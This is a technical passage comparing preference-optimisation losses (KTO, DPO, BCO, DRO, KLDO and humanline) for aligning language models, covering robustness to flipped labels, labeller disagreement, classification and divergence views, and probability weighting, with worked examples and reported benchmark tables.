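This protection develops gradually during training because every answer starts at the reference point, so a wrong label seen early has its full effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data to reduce the risk of underfitting difficult but correctly labelled examples, but a lower $\beta$ also weakens the protection. With $\beta=0.01$, an answer 40 nats below the reference point keeps 96% of the maximum factor, whether its label is right or wrong.

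Statisticians call a method redescending if an observation's influence falls back to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, proved that DPO, IPO and three noise-resistant variants of DPO lack this property. Their abstract extends the claim to all existing alignment methods, but the theorem does not cover KTO. Proposition 4.1 of the KTO paper suggests that KTO may well be redescending, but doesn't prove it, because the proposition describes the update from one example and not the model that results from training.

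Fujisawa and colleagues also designed a redescending loss, Hölder-DPO, which multiplies a flipped pair's influence under DPO by $\sigma(\beta h)^\gamma$, where $h$ is the pair's margin. With $\gamma=1$, the resulting weight has exactly the same shape as KTO's gradient factor. Their default of $\gamma=2$ suppresses extreme pairs even faster. They trained Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B on OpenAssistant with 40% of the labels flipped. Hölder-DPO's win rate was 63.1% for Ministral-8B, compared with 58.0% for DPO, and 64.7% for NeMo-12B, compared with 60.2%. This suggests that ignoring extreme pairs can help a good deal when many labels are wrong.

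### How random errors affect the average update

KTO's logistic curve has another useful property, which works from the first update. Let $\ell$ be the loss on an answer labelled good, with both weights at 1. If the same answer were labelled bad, its loss would be $1-\ell$. When a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss on a truly good answer is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell+\epsilon\,(1-\ell)=(1-2\epsilon)\,\ell+\epsilon.$$

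Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the average gradient to 60% of its size with clean labels, for both good and bad answers, but does not change its direction. The flips also do not affect the reference point, because KTO estimates it without using labels.

DPO's average update also starts at 60% of its clean size, but its factor becomes $\sigma(-\beta h)-\epsilon$, which reaches zero at a scaled margin of 1.39. Beyond that point, the flipped labels cause the average update to reduce the margin. DPO still ranks the two answers correctly at this margin, so in principle random errors shrink its preference without reversing it. The errors do harm when a model cannot fit all pairs independently and fits some of them less well because it is also fitting wrong labels.

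*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers any pairwise loss for which the losses for a margin and its negative always add up to the same constant. It proves that, with such a loss, label errors do not change which reward function has the lowest expected loss, provided the error rates stay below 50%. However, the loss recovers only the ranking of answers, not how much better one is than another.

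Labels on single answers create an extra complication when one kind of error is more common than the other. Suppose labellers approve 30% of bad answers but reject only 5% of good ones. Compared with error-free labels, KTO's average push is then 90% as large on good answers and 40% as large on bad ones. Both pushes are in the right direction, but the errors act like an unintended class weighting. Pairs avoid this problem because swapping the order of the two answers turns one kind of error into the other.

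Nishimori and colleagues tested a sigmoid loss, which has the same shape as KTO's but takes the margin of a pair. They flipped labels in two datasets, trained Llama-3.2 3B, and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Labels flipped | Anthropic-HH, DPO | Anthropic-HH, sigmoid | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
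| 0% | 84.5 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 63.5 |
| 30% | 81.5 | 83.9 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| 40% | 79.6 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss's lead is larger with 20% of labels flipped than with none, as the theory predicts, but it is no larger at 40% than at 20%. On both datasets, the lead with no labels flipped is more than half the lead at 40%. Errors in the original labels could account for some of that initial lead. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels, and Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of Anthropic-HH's labels are wrong. Neither figure is an exact error rate. The reward model also makes mistakes, and in many of the pairs that Fujisawa and colleagues flagged, both answers gave information in response to a harmful request when a refusal was appropriate, so there may be no right label.

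Noise can hurt DPO much more than the table shows. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO's win rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 50.0% to 34.5% as the share of flipped UltraFeedback labels rose. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) supports the idea behind Proposition 4.1 more directly. Pairs that scored high on the paper's measure of fragility were more often mislabelled, and giving them less weight made training more robust.

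These results make the noise argument the most credible of the three, although it still relies on analogy. The sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO keep both answers of a pair together, so their success supports the shape of KTO's curve but not its single labels or shared reference point. A direct test would flip labels at several rates, split the pairs for KTO, and tune the learning rate separately for each method.

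### Equal preferences with different human values

Theorem 4.2 is meant to show that making preferences more likely is different from making people more satisfied. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same best policy, but KTO's value function can assign different values to the same answer under each.

Say two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference point is 0.5 and $\beta=1$. Their values are $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$ and $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.97 and 0.92, but a labeller still has a 73% chance of preferring the better answer. If the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, the best policy also still gives the better one 73% of the time.

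Both reward functions lead to a model that writes the same answers with the same probabilities, so the theorem gives no reason to think that DPO's policy is worse. It shows only that preferences alone don't determine how satisfied people are with a given policy. Training can't use the constant either, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the implied reward of every answer.

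The revised paper also states explicitly that the theorem assumes the reference point stays fixed when the constant is added. But KTO's ideal reference point is the policy's average reward on the same prompt, so it would also rise by 3, and the values would not change.

Ethayarajh and colleagues say Theorem 4.2 helps explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. But those judges chose between a model's answer and the SFT target for the same prompt, and a constant that depends only on the prompt cancels in that choice, just as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. Human value and preference likelihood could still favour different policies when a model can't fit every example, since the model would then fit different examples under each loss, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

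### When labellers disagree

Theorem 4.3 considers a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. A share $p$ of labellers, more than half, prefers A, and the rest prefer B. Writing $u=\beta\big(r_\theta(x,A)-r_\theta(x,B)\big)$ for the scaled margin, the DPO loss for the prompt is

$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(u)-p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(u)=p$, or $u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting the definition of the implied reward gives the odds of the two answers under DPO's best policy:

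$$\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi(B|x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}.$$

DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A, the response the majority prefers, over B by a factor that depends on the size of the majority. If the reference model favours B by more than this factor, DPO's best policy still produces B more often.

| Share preferring A | Factor with $\beta=0.1$ | Factor with $\beta=0.5$ |
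|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.25 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 16 |

With $p=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the minority answer wins only if the reference model favours it by more than about 58 to 1, a difference of 4.1 nats in log-probability. Whole answers can easily differ by this much. If each token lowers an answer's log-probability by about 1 nat, an answer five tokens longer than another is 148 times less probable. However, the odds between two exact strings are weak evidence of what a model usually writes.

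Whether this is a fault in DPO depends on what one wants from the reference model. If the reference model favours B by 100 to 1, DPO raises the probability of A from 1% to 37%. The labels have a large effect, and B remains more probable only because the objective also rewards staying close to the reference model.

KTO has no advantage when preferences are intransitive in the usual sense, meaning that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the theorem as being about intransitive feedback. If all three preferences are equally common, each answer gets as many good labels as bad ones, so KTO's updates cancel when the two labels have equal weight. DPO also leaves the odds between the answers unchanged, because its loss is lowest when all three implied rewards are equal.

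### KTO's optimum and the moving reference point

After splitting the same labels, KTO's loss for the prompt, with both weights at 1, is

$$1-(2p-1)\big[\sigma(u_A)-\sigma(u_B)\big],$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scaled distances of the two answers from the reference point. If that point is fixed, making A more probable always raises $\sigma(u_A)$ and lowers $\sigma(u_B)$. The loss is then lowest when the policy gives A every time, for any majority and any reference model. The published theorem presents this as KTO's optimum.

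The result can fail if the reference point moves with the policy. Under a policy that always answers A, the average implied reward is A's own, so A sits at the reference point and the bracket equals $0.5-0=0.5$. If the reference model favours B by 30 nats, a policy that gives each answer half the time puts A 15 nats above the average and B 15 nats below. With $\beta=0.1$, the bracket is then $\sigma(1.5)-\sigma(-1.5)=0.64$, so this policy has a lower loss than the one that always answers A.

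KTO does not follow the gradient of that loss, because it holds the reference point constant during each update. The revised theorem accordingly makes a smaller claim, about the direction of the update instead of the optimum. Let $\delta$ be the log odds of A over B, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the slopes $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ for the two answers. Then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}}{\partial\delta}=-\beta(2p-1)\big[\pi_\theta(B|x)\,s_A+\pi_\theta(A|x)\,s_B\big]<0.$$

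Every KTO gradient step favours A, though the steps shrink as the answers move away from the reference point, whereas DPO stops once the margin matches the share of labellers who prefer A.

This proof requires equal weights. Suppose a developer sets $\lambda_U=2.25$ and $\lambda_D=1$, in line with Tversky and Kahneman's median loss aversion. If 60% of labellers prefer A, the total weight on A is 0.6 for its good labels and $0.4\times2.25=0.9$ for its bad ones. KTO then pushes against both answers, and in a real model their probability would move to other text. KTO would reinforce an answer only if more than 69% of labellers supported it.

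The example also assumes that the same pair is judged more than once. If each pair has only one label, no pair has conflicting labels, so DPO's optimal margin is infinite for every pair. Disagreement then affects training only when similar prompts have conflicting labels, and its effect depends on how the model generalises between them, which the theorem does not cover.

### Majorities and minorities

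Whether favouring the majority is desirable depends on why labellers disagree. If 40% of them misread the question, the majority is right, but if 60% want a short explanation and 40% need a longer one, nobody has made a mistake. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models mislabelled pairs and uncertain preferences as separate kinds of noise. KTO's loss treats them identically. The same property makes it insensitive to random errors and to the size of a dissenting minority, since a 95% majority and a 55% majority push the policy in the same direction.

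Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper's impact statement. They say that resolving contradictions in favour of the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, including those in the tradition of the philosopher John Rawls. They also say that the people in feedback datasets don't represent the wider population. Models influence what their users prefer, so wide deployment could make preferences more uniform. But binary feedback is cheaper to collect, which could make it easier to gather the views of under-represented groups and to train different models for different users.

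DPO protects minority preferences less than the contrast with KTO suggests. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that treats A and B equally, DPO gives A a probability of 98% when 60% of preferences favor it. DPO would reproduce the 60:40 split only with $\beta=1$. At the usual setting, both methods nearly eliminate the minority's answer, so a developer who wants to preserve variety would need another approach, such as including information about the user in the prompt.

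### Choosing between the two losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is naturally binary, especially if the numbers of good and bad labels are unequal. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the data contain little noise or contradiction, because KTO may underfit. If the data contain enough of either, they expect KTO to do better because its worst case is better. They explain their own results the same way, since public datasets combine many people's judgements and even AI-generated preferences can be noisy.

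The recommendation to use KTO for binary feedback is sound because DPO can't use such data directly. The advice on pairs is plausible but gives no threshold for "enough" noise. Contradictory preferences are also a weaker reason than noise to switch to KTO. A developer can at least have several people label a sample of pairs and measure how often they agree.

Cleaning the data is another option. Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to find suspect pairs in Anthropic-HH and removed them. A model trained with ordinary DPO on the cleaned data had a higher win rate than one trained with Hölder-DPO on the original data.

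## Other losses that learn from single labelled answers

KTO is one of several losses that can learn from a prompt, a single answer and a label or score. The others differ from it mainly in the baseline they subtract from an answer's implied reward and in how much weight they give to answers the model currently gets wrong. Most are not based on prospect theory, so comparing them with KTO helps show whether KTO needs it.

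### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as ordinary classification. A classifier usually computes a number called a logit and passes it through the logistic function to get a probability. In Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the logit is $\beta$ times the answer's implied reward, minus a shift $\delta$. The policy itself therefore predicts whether an answer is good, with probability $\sigma(\beta r_\theta(x,y)-\delta)$. Training minimises binary cross-entropy:

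$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta r_\theta-\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta-\beta r_\theta)\big].$$

The policy can predict "good" more confidently only by making the answer more probable than the reference model does.

This loss has a close link to DPO. For a preference pair, write $a$ and $b$ for the scaled implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and set $\delta$ to zero. Multiplying out gives

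$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})=1+e^{-(a-b)}+e^{-a}+e^{b}.$$

The log of the left side is the cross-entropy for the pair, and the log of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The other two terms are positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger than the DPO loss. Reducing the cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier never compares the two answers.

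At the start of training, the upper bound is 1.39 and the DPO loss is 0.69, so the bound is not very tight. Jung and colleagues concede that minimising an upper bound does not always minimise the quantity it bounds.

### The reward shift

Subtracting the same $\delta$ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because that loss depends only on their difference. The cross-entropy does change, so a good choice of $\delta$ lowers the upper bound it places on the DPO loss. For a single pair, the best choice is the midpoint of the two scaled rewards.

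Suppose training has made both answers less probable, with scaled rewards of −2 for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one. The DPO loss is 0.05. Without a shift, the cross-entropy is 2.13, because it heavily penalises a preferred answer whose reward is below zero. With $\delta=-3.5$, the preferred answer is above the threshold and the rejected one is below it, so the cross-entropy drops to 0.40.

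Unpaired data have no midpoints, so BCO sets $\delta$ halfway between the mean scaled reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones. It smooths this estimate from batch to batch with a moving average.

Unlike KTO's reference point, $\delta$ can fall below zero, and Jung and colleagues argue that it has to. For answers written by the reference model, the average implied reward is the negative of a KL divergence, so it falls as the policy moves away from that model. In their runs, KTO's reference point collapsed to zero early in training, and its policy stayed closer to the reference model than BCO's or DPO's did. They had first run SFT on the preferred answers, and Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect the estimate to reach zero in that case. The two groups disagree about whether this does any harm.

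BCO also gives up KTO's flat lower tail. Like DPO, it keeps learning from difficult answers with correct labels, and from wrong labels too.

### When praise and complaints concern different prompts

The link to DPO assumes that a good and a bad answer share a prompt. User feedback comes with no such guarantee. If people mostly praise recipes and mostly complain about code, a classifier can lower its loss by recognising the topic. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of examples with good and bad labels. With equal numbers of each, the best possible logit is

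$$\log\frac{p_+(x,y)}{p_-(x,y)}=\log\frac{p_+(y|x)}{p_-(y|x)}+\log\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}.$$

Only the first term reflects the answer's quality. The second is the same for every answer to a prompt, and a policy cannot represent it properly because its probabilities for each prompt must sum to one. Training may still push the policy to fit the second term by raising the probability of whatever recipe answers are in the data.

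Importance weighting is the usual remedy. If recipes account for 40% of the good labels and 10% of the bad ones, each bad recipe answer should count four times. With all prompts weighted this way, the two sets match and the second term vanishes. A second classifier, which sees only the prompt, can estimate these weights. The 2025 version of BCO does not include this correction. Its experiments hardly needed it, since every prompt came with two answers, but a developer using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product would need it. So would a developer using KTO on such data, because KTO's reference point is also shared across prompts.

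### BCO and KTO in experiments

Jung and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test set. BCO performed about as well as DPO, and KTO usually did worse than both. Plain cross-entropy with $\delta=0$ performed much like KTO, so on these data most of BCO's advantage over KTO came from the shift $\delta$. Replacing KTO's bounded curve with a logarithm made little difference by itself.

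That is hard to reconcile with the KTO ablation, where the "concave" variant, which uses the same logarithm, scored well below standard KTO. The two experiments used different models, data and judges, and no published run shows which of these differences matters.

A further test used HelpSteer2, in which people score answers for helpfulness. Jung and colleagues labelled an answer good if it scored 4 and bad if it scored 3 or less. The table gives their results on MT-Bench, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which reports a win rate against an early version of GPT-4:

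| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.86 |
| With DPO | 8.17 | 25.99 | 29.50 |
| With KTO | 8.24 | 23.42 | 27.81 |
| With BCO | 8.32 | 28.61 | 31.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.43 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| With DPO | 8.40 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
| With KTO | 8.30 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| With BCO | 8.59 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

BCO scored higher than KTO in every column. Its 5-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama is far larger than the variation between the three training runs, though the Arena-Hard intervals overlap for both models. All three methods slightly lowered Qwen's score on AlpacaEval 2.

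The comparison may be unfair to KTO. Only 39% of the HelpSteer2 answers were labelled good, so KTO's weighting rule requires a larger $\lambda_D$, the weight on good answers. The appendix instead reports setting $\lambda_U$, the weight on bad answers, to 1.58. That would lower the ratio of total good weight to total bad weight from 0.63 to 0.40, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend at least 1. For BCO, Jung and colleagues sampled the good answers more often, which reduces the imbalance. If the appendix is accurate, part of BCO's lead on HelpSteer2 may come from KTO's weights.

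### Direct Reward Optimisation

KTO and BCO compare every answer in a batch with one shared number. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, learn a separate baseline for each prompt, and they can use any numerical score, including a thumbs-up coded as 1. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), starts from the same equation as DPO. Under the best policy, the reward $r(x,y)$ equals $\tau r_\theta(x,y)+V(x)$, where $\tau$ plays the part of DPO's $\beta$ and $V(x)$ is the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that DPO cancels. DRO trains a second network to estimate $V$ and minimises the squared error:

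$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\,r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1, a thumbs-down as 0, and $\tau=1$. If users would approve of half the reference model's answers to a prompt, the correct $V$ is 0.62, and the target implied reward is 0.38 nats for a good answer and −0.62 for a bad one. If users would approve of 90%, $V$ is 0.93 and the targets are 0.07 and −0.93. A thumbs-up on an easy prompt therefore changes the model very little, while a thumbs-down changes it more, a distinction that KTO and BCO cannot make.

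DRO pulls back an answer that overshoots its target, so, like IPO, it is not a human-aware loss. It also treats outliers in the opposite way to KTO. On the first of these prompts, a good answer that had sunk to −38 nats would exert about 100 times as much force as it did at the start of training, which is dangerous if the label is wrong.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger. They tried three values of $\beta$ for KTO and kept the best, but ran DRO with a default setting.

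DRO still had an advantage in its data, because it trained on the numerical scores, whereas KTO saw only whether each score was above the average for its batch. The same answer could therefore be labelled good in one batch and bad in another. KTO also did best at $\beta=5$, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have helped. The result is decent evidence that scores are worth keeping when they exist, but weaker evidence about how the two methods compare on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

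In an ablation, DRO's win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 72.1% when it used a single baseline value for the whole batch. The baseline matters because the data are offline. Errors in $V$ would average out of the policy's reward gradient if the policy had generated the answers itself, but with old answers they bias the policy. Learning $V$ requires a second full network, because the win rate dropped to 55.5% when the policy and $V$ shared parameters.

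### Learning from only good or only bad answers

If a model fails every attempt at a hard programming task, the developer has only bad examples to train on. Unlikelihood training, an early technique for such examples, adds a loss of $-\log(1-\pi_\theta(y_t|c_t))$ for each token that the model should avoid. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's log-probability is $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so it is large for a likely token and shrinks as the token becomes rare. Minimising the log-probability of a bad answer directly lacks this weighting, so the gradient with respect to that log-probability stays the same however unlikely the answer becomes.

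Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, supply the brake with a KL term. Their method maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, this is SFT on the good answers. With $\alpha=0$, it learns from bad answers alone.

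The derivation treats alignment as probabilistic inference. The policy should imitate the reference model's answers with the failures filtered out, so its target distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,p(\text{good}|x,y)$. Since $p(\text{good})=1-p(\text{bad})$, imitating the filtered answers amounts to imitating all of the reference model's answers, through the KL term, and then subtracting the bad ones.

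Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the only feedback is that C is bad. With $\beta=5$, the best policy gives A 62.5%, B 37.5% and C 0%, which is the same as removing C and rescaling the other two probabilities to sum to one. With $\beta=10$, C keeps 11%. Below 5, the penalty on C outweighs the KL term and the objective has no maximum. This critical value is one divided by the share of bad answers (here 1/0.2 = 5). Because that share varies from prompt to prompt, Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a single $\beta$ and tune it.

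KTO would also eventually stop lowering C's probability, because its curve flattens. But it has no term that keeps the probabilities of A and B in proportion, and in a real model the probability taken from C could go to text worse than C.

### KTO as a classifier with a bounded loss

BCO's logic also applies to KTO, with a classifier that calls an answer good when its implied reward is above the reference point. If $\beta$ is very large, KTO's logistic curve is almost a step, so each correctly classified answer has a loss of about 0 and each error a loss of about 1, and the average loss is approximately the classifier's error rate. At ordinary values of $\beta$, KTO minimises a smoothed version of that error rate. Each answer adds at most 1 to the total loss.

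KTO's bounded loss discards information that BCO's cross-entropy keeps, because its minimum depends only on whether approval is more likely than not. Suppose 70% of readers would approve of an answer. BCO's expected loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.7, which with $\beta=0.1$ puts the answer 8.5 nats above the threshold. KTO's expected loss, with equal weights, is $0.7-0.4\,\sigma$, which keeps falling as $\sigma$ approaches 1.

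### Alignment losses as measures of divergence

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, take the classification view further. A good classifier is possible only if good and bad answers differ, so the lowest loss it can reach measures how far apart the two distributions are. Adding the average loss on good answers to the average on bad ones, they obtain

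$$\min\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=1-D_{\text{TV}}(p_+,p_-),\qquad \min\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=\log4-2D_{\text{JS}}(p_+,p_-).$$

Total variation, $D_{\text{TV}}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers. If 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones are refusals, and nothing else distinguishes them, the total variation is 0.5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, $D_{\text{JS}}$, is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their even mixture. The minimum of DPO's loss has no known formula of this kind, only a bound that involves total variation.

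The losses therefore have different optimal policies. Let $R$ be an answer's probability among good answers divided by its probability among bad ones. BCO's optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $R^{1/\beta}$ and renormalises. KTO's removes every answer with $R$ below 1, even if it is only slightly below. On the earlier prompt, where 60% of labellers prefer A to B, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of A by 58 and BCO multiplies them by about 3,300. KTO removes B, so the odds of A grow without limit.

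The formula for KTO holds only if its threshold can take any value, which in practice it can't. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and readers always approve of A and reject B. Total variation is 1, so the predicted minimum loss is zero. But A's probability can at most double, a gain of 0.69 nats, and KTO clamps its reference point so that it cannot go below zero. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on A never falls below 0.48. BCO's shift can fall as B's reward falls, and its loss does approach zero. The restriction is weaker for one exact long answer, whose probability can grow much more, but this example supports Jung and colleagues' criticism of the clamp.

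### What the divergence account predicts

Total variation and DPO's quantity respond less than the Jensen-Shannon and KL divergences when two distributions are already far apart. Haldar and colleagues therefore expect BCO to separate safe prompts from harmful ones more sharply than KTO or DPO. They also designed a loss around the KL divergence, called KLDO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLDO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\beta r_\theta]+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[e^{\beta r_\theta}\big].$$

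This loss needs no reference point, because adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Among bad answers, those with the highest implied rewards get the most weight. With $\beta=0.1$, if two bad answers have implied rewards of 10 and −10 nats, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. KTO with a reference point of zero would weight them equally. Another recent method, from *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, uses binary labels to adapt a model to individual users.

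Haldar and colleagues trained five models on prompts with one compliant answer and one refusal. Compliance was the good answer for safe prompts and the bad one for harmful prompts. They then measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts, where a higher number means less overlap. They also measured how often adversarial prompts from a benchmark called AdvBench succeeded. Each cell gives the distance and then the attack success rate:

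| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.91; 6.2% | 3.71; 13.3% | 6.50; 4.7% | 5.75; 10.8% |
| Llama-2-7B after SFT | 3.67; 21.2% | 4.06; 3.3% | 3.43; 0.0% | 4.42; 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.20; 5.0% | 1.76; 4.2% | 2.91; 1.7% | 10.13; 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.02; 87.7% | 5.01; 40.4% | 8.94; 3.1% | 5.98; 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.10; 4.6% | 4.25; 1.0% | 11.77; 0.6% | 9.19; 0.2% |

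The results mostly follow the predicted order. KTO separated the prompts better than DPO on all five models, and BCO did better than KTO on four. BCO also resisted attacks better than KTO every time. However, the link between separation and resistance is weaker than the theory suggests. On Llama-2, BCO had the worst separation of the four methods but still blocked every attack. Across all configurations, the correlation between separation and attack success was −0.44, so separation accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

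A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. When GPT-4o compared each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of the KLDO model, KTO had a higher win rate than BCO on three of the five models. On Llama-2, where BCO blocked every attack, BCO won only 32% of its comparisons, while KTO won 47%. Jung and colleagues found BCO more useful than KTO on every benchmark, but that advantage did not hold in this setting.

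The theory also has a gap. The divergence between good and bad answers is a property of the data, and each loss measures it on its own scale, so a loss that gives a larger value need not produce a model with better-separated representations. The gradients are a more plausible cause, since BCO continues to update the model on answers where KTO's gradient is close to zero.

### Psychology or classification

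The prospect-theory and classification readings of KTO share a formula, so many results fit both, including the poor scores of the concave variant. Both readings can also be true, but of different stages. Prospect theory may describe how a person chooses between thumbs-up and thumbs-down, while classification describes how a model learns from those labels.

Under the psychological interpretation, the reference point should reflect what people expect from the model, whereas under the classifier interpretation it only needs to be the threshold that best separates the two labels, which can be negative. The success of BCO's shift favours the classifier interpretation, but BCO also changes the curve. Combining KTO's curve with BCO's shift would isolate the effect of the threshold.

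The two views also make different predictions for clean labels, such as those from a program that checks whether code runs. These labels don't reflect human values, and almost none are wrong. The classification view predicts that BCO should do at least as well as KTO on them, because the hard examples are worth learning, and that KTO should catch up as experimenters flip more labels. If KTO's curve instead captures something about how people value answers, KTO should have an advantage when people judge the model, even with clean labels, and that advantage should depend little on the error rate.

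## Probability weighting, clipping and online training

KTO leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that describes how people perceive probability. A year after KTO appeared, Liu and colleagues, including Ethayarajh, added it back in a method called humanline. They also use probability weighting to explain why online training, on answers newly sampled from the policy, tends to produce better models than offline training on a fixed set of answers. This question applies to DPO and GRPO as much as to KTO.

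### Weighting cumulative probabilities

In the 1992 version of prospect theory, people distort cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of an outcome at least as good as a given one. For gains, a cumulative probability $a$ becomes

$$\Omega(a)=\frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma}+(1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ nothing changes. The median exponent among Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. An exponent of 0.61 turns a 1% chance into 5.5% and a 99% chance into 91%. The weight of a particular gain $z_i$ is the distorted probability of doing at least that well minus the distorted probability of doing better:

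$$\omega(z_i)=\Omega\big(P(z\ge z_i)\big)-\Omega\big(P(z>z_i)\big).$$

Losses work the same way, counting from the worst loss.

Suppose a gamble has a 60% chance of winning \$50, a 20% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100. The chance of winning at least \$50 is 80%, which the weighting function turns into 0.607. It turns the 20% chance of winning \$100 into 0.261. The \$100 prize therefore has a weight of 0.26, more than its probability of 0.20, and the \$50 prize has a weight of $0.607-0.261\approx0.35$, much less than its probability of 0.60.

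This distortion is enough to reverse a decision. The gamble has an expected value of \$30, and its subjective value is about +4.4 under the median value function with plain probabilities, so a person should accept it. With the distorted weights, including 0.26 for the loss, the subjective value drops to about −7.4, and the person should refuse.

### Why answers from the current policy might fit better

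Liu and colleagues treat an answer's implied reward as the outcome, as KTO does, and assume that people distort its probabilities as they do those of monetary gambles. The training answers should then appear in the proportions that people perceive. If $\omega$ is the perceived distribution of implied rewards and $Q$ is their distribution in the training data, the resulting error in estimated human utility $u$ satisfies

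$$|u_\omega-u_Q|\le\|v\|_\infty\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,Q)},$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value that the value function can take. Data that resemble human perception more closely thus guarantee a smaller error.

Suppose a prompt's desirable answers have low, middle or high implied rewards, and the current policy produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With $\gamma=0.61$, a person perceives them as 63%, 18% and 19%. The last column gives each source's KL divergence from that perception:

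| Source of answers | Low | Middle | High | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.06 |
| A weaker model | 85% | 13% | 2% | 0.29 |
| A stronger model | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.44 |
| A well-chosen fixed dataset | 60% | 22% | 18% | 0.004 |

The policy's own answers match the perceived distribution more closely than either other model's answers do, which is how Liu and colleagues explain the success of online training. The last row illustrates their second claim, that the source of the data does not itself matter, since a fixed dataset with the right mixture would do even better than the policy's own answers.

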